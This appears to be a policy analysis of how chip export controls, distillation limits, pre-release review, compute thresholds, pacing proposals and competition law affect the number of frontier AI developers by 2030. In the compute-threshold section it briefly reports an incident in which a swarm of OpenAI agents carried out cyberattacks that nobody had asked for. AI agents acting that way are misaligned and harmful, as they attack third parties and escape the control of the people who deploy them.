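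Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter export controls argue that such controls would speed up China's own chip production. If strict controls turned weak Chinese production into strong production, the United States would have five times as much computing as China with or without them, and the controls would have achieved nothing by 2030. Rhodium Group expects American policy to stay between the strict and loose extremes. The Commerce Department has already moved in both directions this year. In January it began considering exports of chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

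Outside China, the November rule could help some developers and hurt others. Chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent become available to other customers. The index price for Nvidia's newer B300 chip fell 7% after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times, though one month's change is weak evidence of a lasting effect. But the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and restores older requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Qualifying American companies are exempt in the five newly added countries. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to buy chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one, which strengthens the largest suppliers.

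### Restricting distillation

American officials and companies also want to stop challengers from training on the leaders' models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), an American official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

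Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of service and technical safeguards. The safeguards seem to be working. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date, partly because of the safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The new chip rule could delay the model until at least the first quarter of 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, better design partly made up for the larger model's delay.

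Reuters notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since a developer that learns from a stronger model needs less computing power. Restricting both chips and distillation is therefore more effective than restricting either alone. Safeguards against distillation are hard to limit to one country, so European and American start-ups that rely on it would also fall further behind, even though no government meant to slow them down.

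### Permission to release a model

American developers face a different kind of control. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

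Anthropic could afford the interruption. Its annualised revenue was $47 billion in late May, or about $129 million a day. If the two models brought in half of that, losing them for 19 days cost about $1.2 billion, but Anthropic still had other models to sell. A start-up whose only model was banned would have had no revenue, and its investors might not have waited for the ban to end.

Unclear rules add to the smaller company's problem. The administration has not published the framework, and Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has seen it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process.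 A large developer can ask officials directly what they expect, while a newcomer may not learn that its model is covered until it tries to release it. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some in the industry would now prefer the Biden administration's approach.

In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order contains the beginnings of a workable system but should have been mandatory. With a published, mandatory system, newcomers would at least know what to prepare for.

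The 30-day wait puts the leading developers at a disadvantage. Moonshot's last two large models came out two to three months after the best closed ones. If an American developer waits a month and its foreign challengers do not, it loses between a third and half of the time it has to sell a model before a comparable one can be downloaded for free. This helps followers catch up, but it also reduces the income that pays for frontier research.

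### Do compliance costs keep small developers out?

Testing, audits and safety reports cost much the same for a small developer as for a large one. If they cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on research compute, but 11% of what MiniMax spent at its 2025 rate.

Compliance costs hardly matter at the frontier. In the entry model's main example, each of the three developers has $11 billion a year left after paying to stay at the frontier, so compliance would have to cost more than that to force one out, and ordinary testing requirements cost far less.

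Legislators can spare smaller developers by applying the rules only above a compute threshold. Training compute is useful for this because it rises with a developer's spending, as Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk. Their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An American order from 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. Existing estimates suggest which models each threshold would cover:

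| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | About 1.5 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | No |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP now excludes many of the best models. As an example, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that rules relying on 10^26 alone did not cover an incident at Hugging Face in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, according to IT之家. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

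The lower threshold will also reach more small companies as training costs fall. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million to $41 million today and may cost $6 million to $10 million by early 2030. Heim and Koessler foresaw this problem and suggested updating thresholds and combining them with other measures, such as the number of users. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier safety, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has also argued that rules should spare small companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare notes.

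Costs rise further if every state writes its own rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. A single federal standard would help a small developer more than Anthropic, which can afford lawyers in every state.

### Slowing the frontier

Leading companies have also begun to discuss limiting their own progress. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September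 plan, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model is part of the same effort.

A delay helps followers because matching a known capability keeps getting cheaper. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year and spread immediately, the cost of matching the leader's current model falls during a wait by:

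- 7% in 14 days
- 19% in six weeks
- 36% in 90 days

These are upper limits, because leaders would keep improving their models in other ways during the wait. Followers would also have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker models to distil.

A lasting cap could do more to widen the field by ending the race to outspend competitors. If developers gained nothing from raising their research budgets beyond $50 billion a year, a $1 trillion market could support four of them, compared with three if each spent $100 billion. But they might compete through marketing or cheaper service instead, which would use up some of the savings.

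Whether regulation helps followers catch up depends on what the law limits. Suppose the leader scores 170 on some index of capability and a follower scores 160. If the law lets every developer improve by at most 10 points a year, the follower can't close the gap while the leader improves at that rate. Such a limit would have made xAI's rapid rise impossible. If the law instead sets a common ceiling of 175, the follower can catch up.

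Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently leading the race and also wants to slow it. Anthropic would gain from a pause that preserved its lead. But it has also accepted burdens that its competitors have not, including the 14-day wait, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the proposal. A government could answer part of the objection by choosing the ceiling itself and exempting developers well below it.

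Companies can't easily agree on such limits alone. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition authorities are normally suspicious of rivals that agree to develop products more slowly, because customers may pay the same for less advanced products. Pacing would probably also come with tighter chip controls. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of pacing reason that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Together, pacing and chip controls could therefore help smaller American developers catch up while keeping Chinese ones out.

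### Competition law

Merger law already guards against the most obvious threat to the number of developers, which is one leader buying another. Under the guidelines that American competition agencies adopted in 2023, officials add up the squares of all companies' market shares. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Five equal developers would start at 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a merger of any two would raise that to 2,800.

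The law is weaker against deals that stop short of a merger, such as Microsoft's with Inflection AI. American law can also allow a firm to buy a failing company when no less harmful buyer exists. Merger review would therefore be least effective in a crash, when Wheeler expects the largest firms to take over their rivals.

Stricter review of partnerships could narrow the field, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew through the same cloud deals in which the Federal Trade Commission's staff saw risks. Regulators could do less damage by restricting particular terms, such as exclusivity or access to a developer's confidential information, while still allowing the investment.

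Rules on access to cloud computing would probably have a small effect. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a competitor and is due to end switching fees in January 2027. This makes it easier to leave a supplier, but a developer would still have to find another one with 100,000 spare chips. A stronger rule could require cloud companies to offer scarce chips to all developers on equal terms. That would help a newcomer with plenty of money, but cloud companies might build less capacity if they could not promise it to their best customers in advance.

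### Computing for public research

Public computing programmes are much too small to create a frontier developer. The proposed budget for the US National AI Research Resource is $433 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute in four days. That would buy between one and three training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, if the programme spent it on nothing else. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of Europe's largest public AI computers, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy the whole machine for almost a year and a half.

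These programmes may still help companies near the frontier, because academics publish their discoveries and followers lag less when methods spread quickly. Public researchers could also rediscover methods that the leaders keep secret, but they can't test many of those methods at the scale where the methods matter most.

The table gives each rule's likely effect on the number of frontier developers in 2030, with its status in early December 2026:

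| Rule | Effect on the number | Strength of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Lower, by making a Chinese frontier developer less likely | Moderate: insiders' expectations and Rhodium Group's scenarios | In force; some data centres have until February 2027 to get licences |
| Limits on distillation | Lower, since followers lag further behind | Weak to moderate: one delayed model, with several causes | Company terms and safeguards |
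| US review before release | Unclear; riskiest for developers with one model | Weak: one forced withdrawal | Voluntary on paper; framework unpublished |
| Safety duties above a compute threshold | Almost none at the frontier | Fairly strong: costs are tiny beside research budgets | EU law at 10^25 FLOP; California law at 10^26 |
| Pacing with a common ceiling | Higher | Weak: theory only | Proposed |
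| Pacing by each developer's own rate | Unchanged or lower, since newcomers can't catch up | Weak: theory only | Proposed |
| Merger review | Prevents some losses | Moderate: clear rules, but no test between frontier developers | In force |
| Cloud switching rules | Slightly higher at most | Weak | In force in the EU |
| Public research computing | Almost none directly | Strong: budgets are far too small | Small programmes running |
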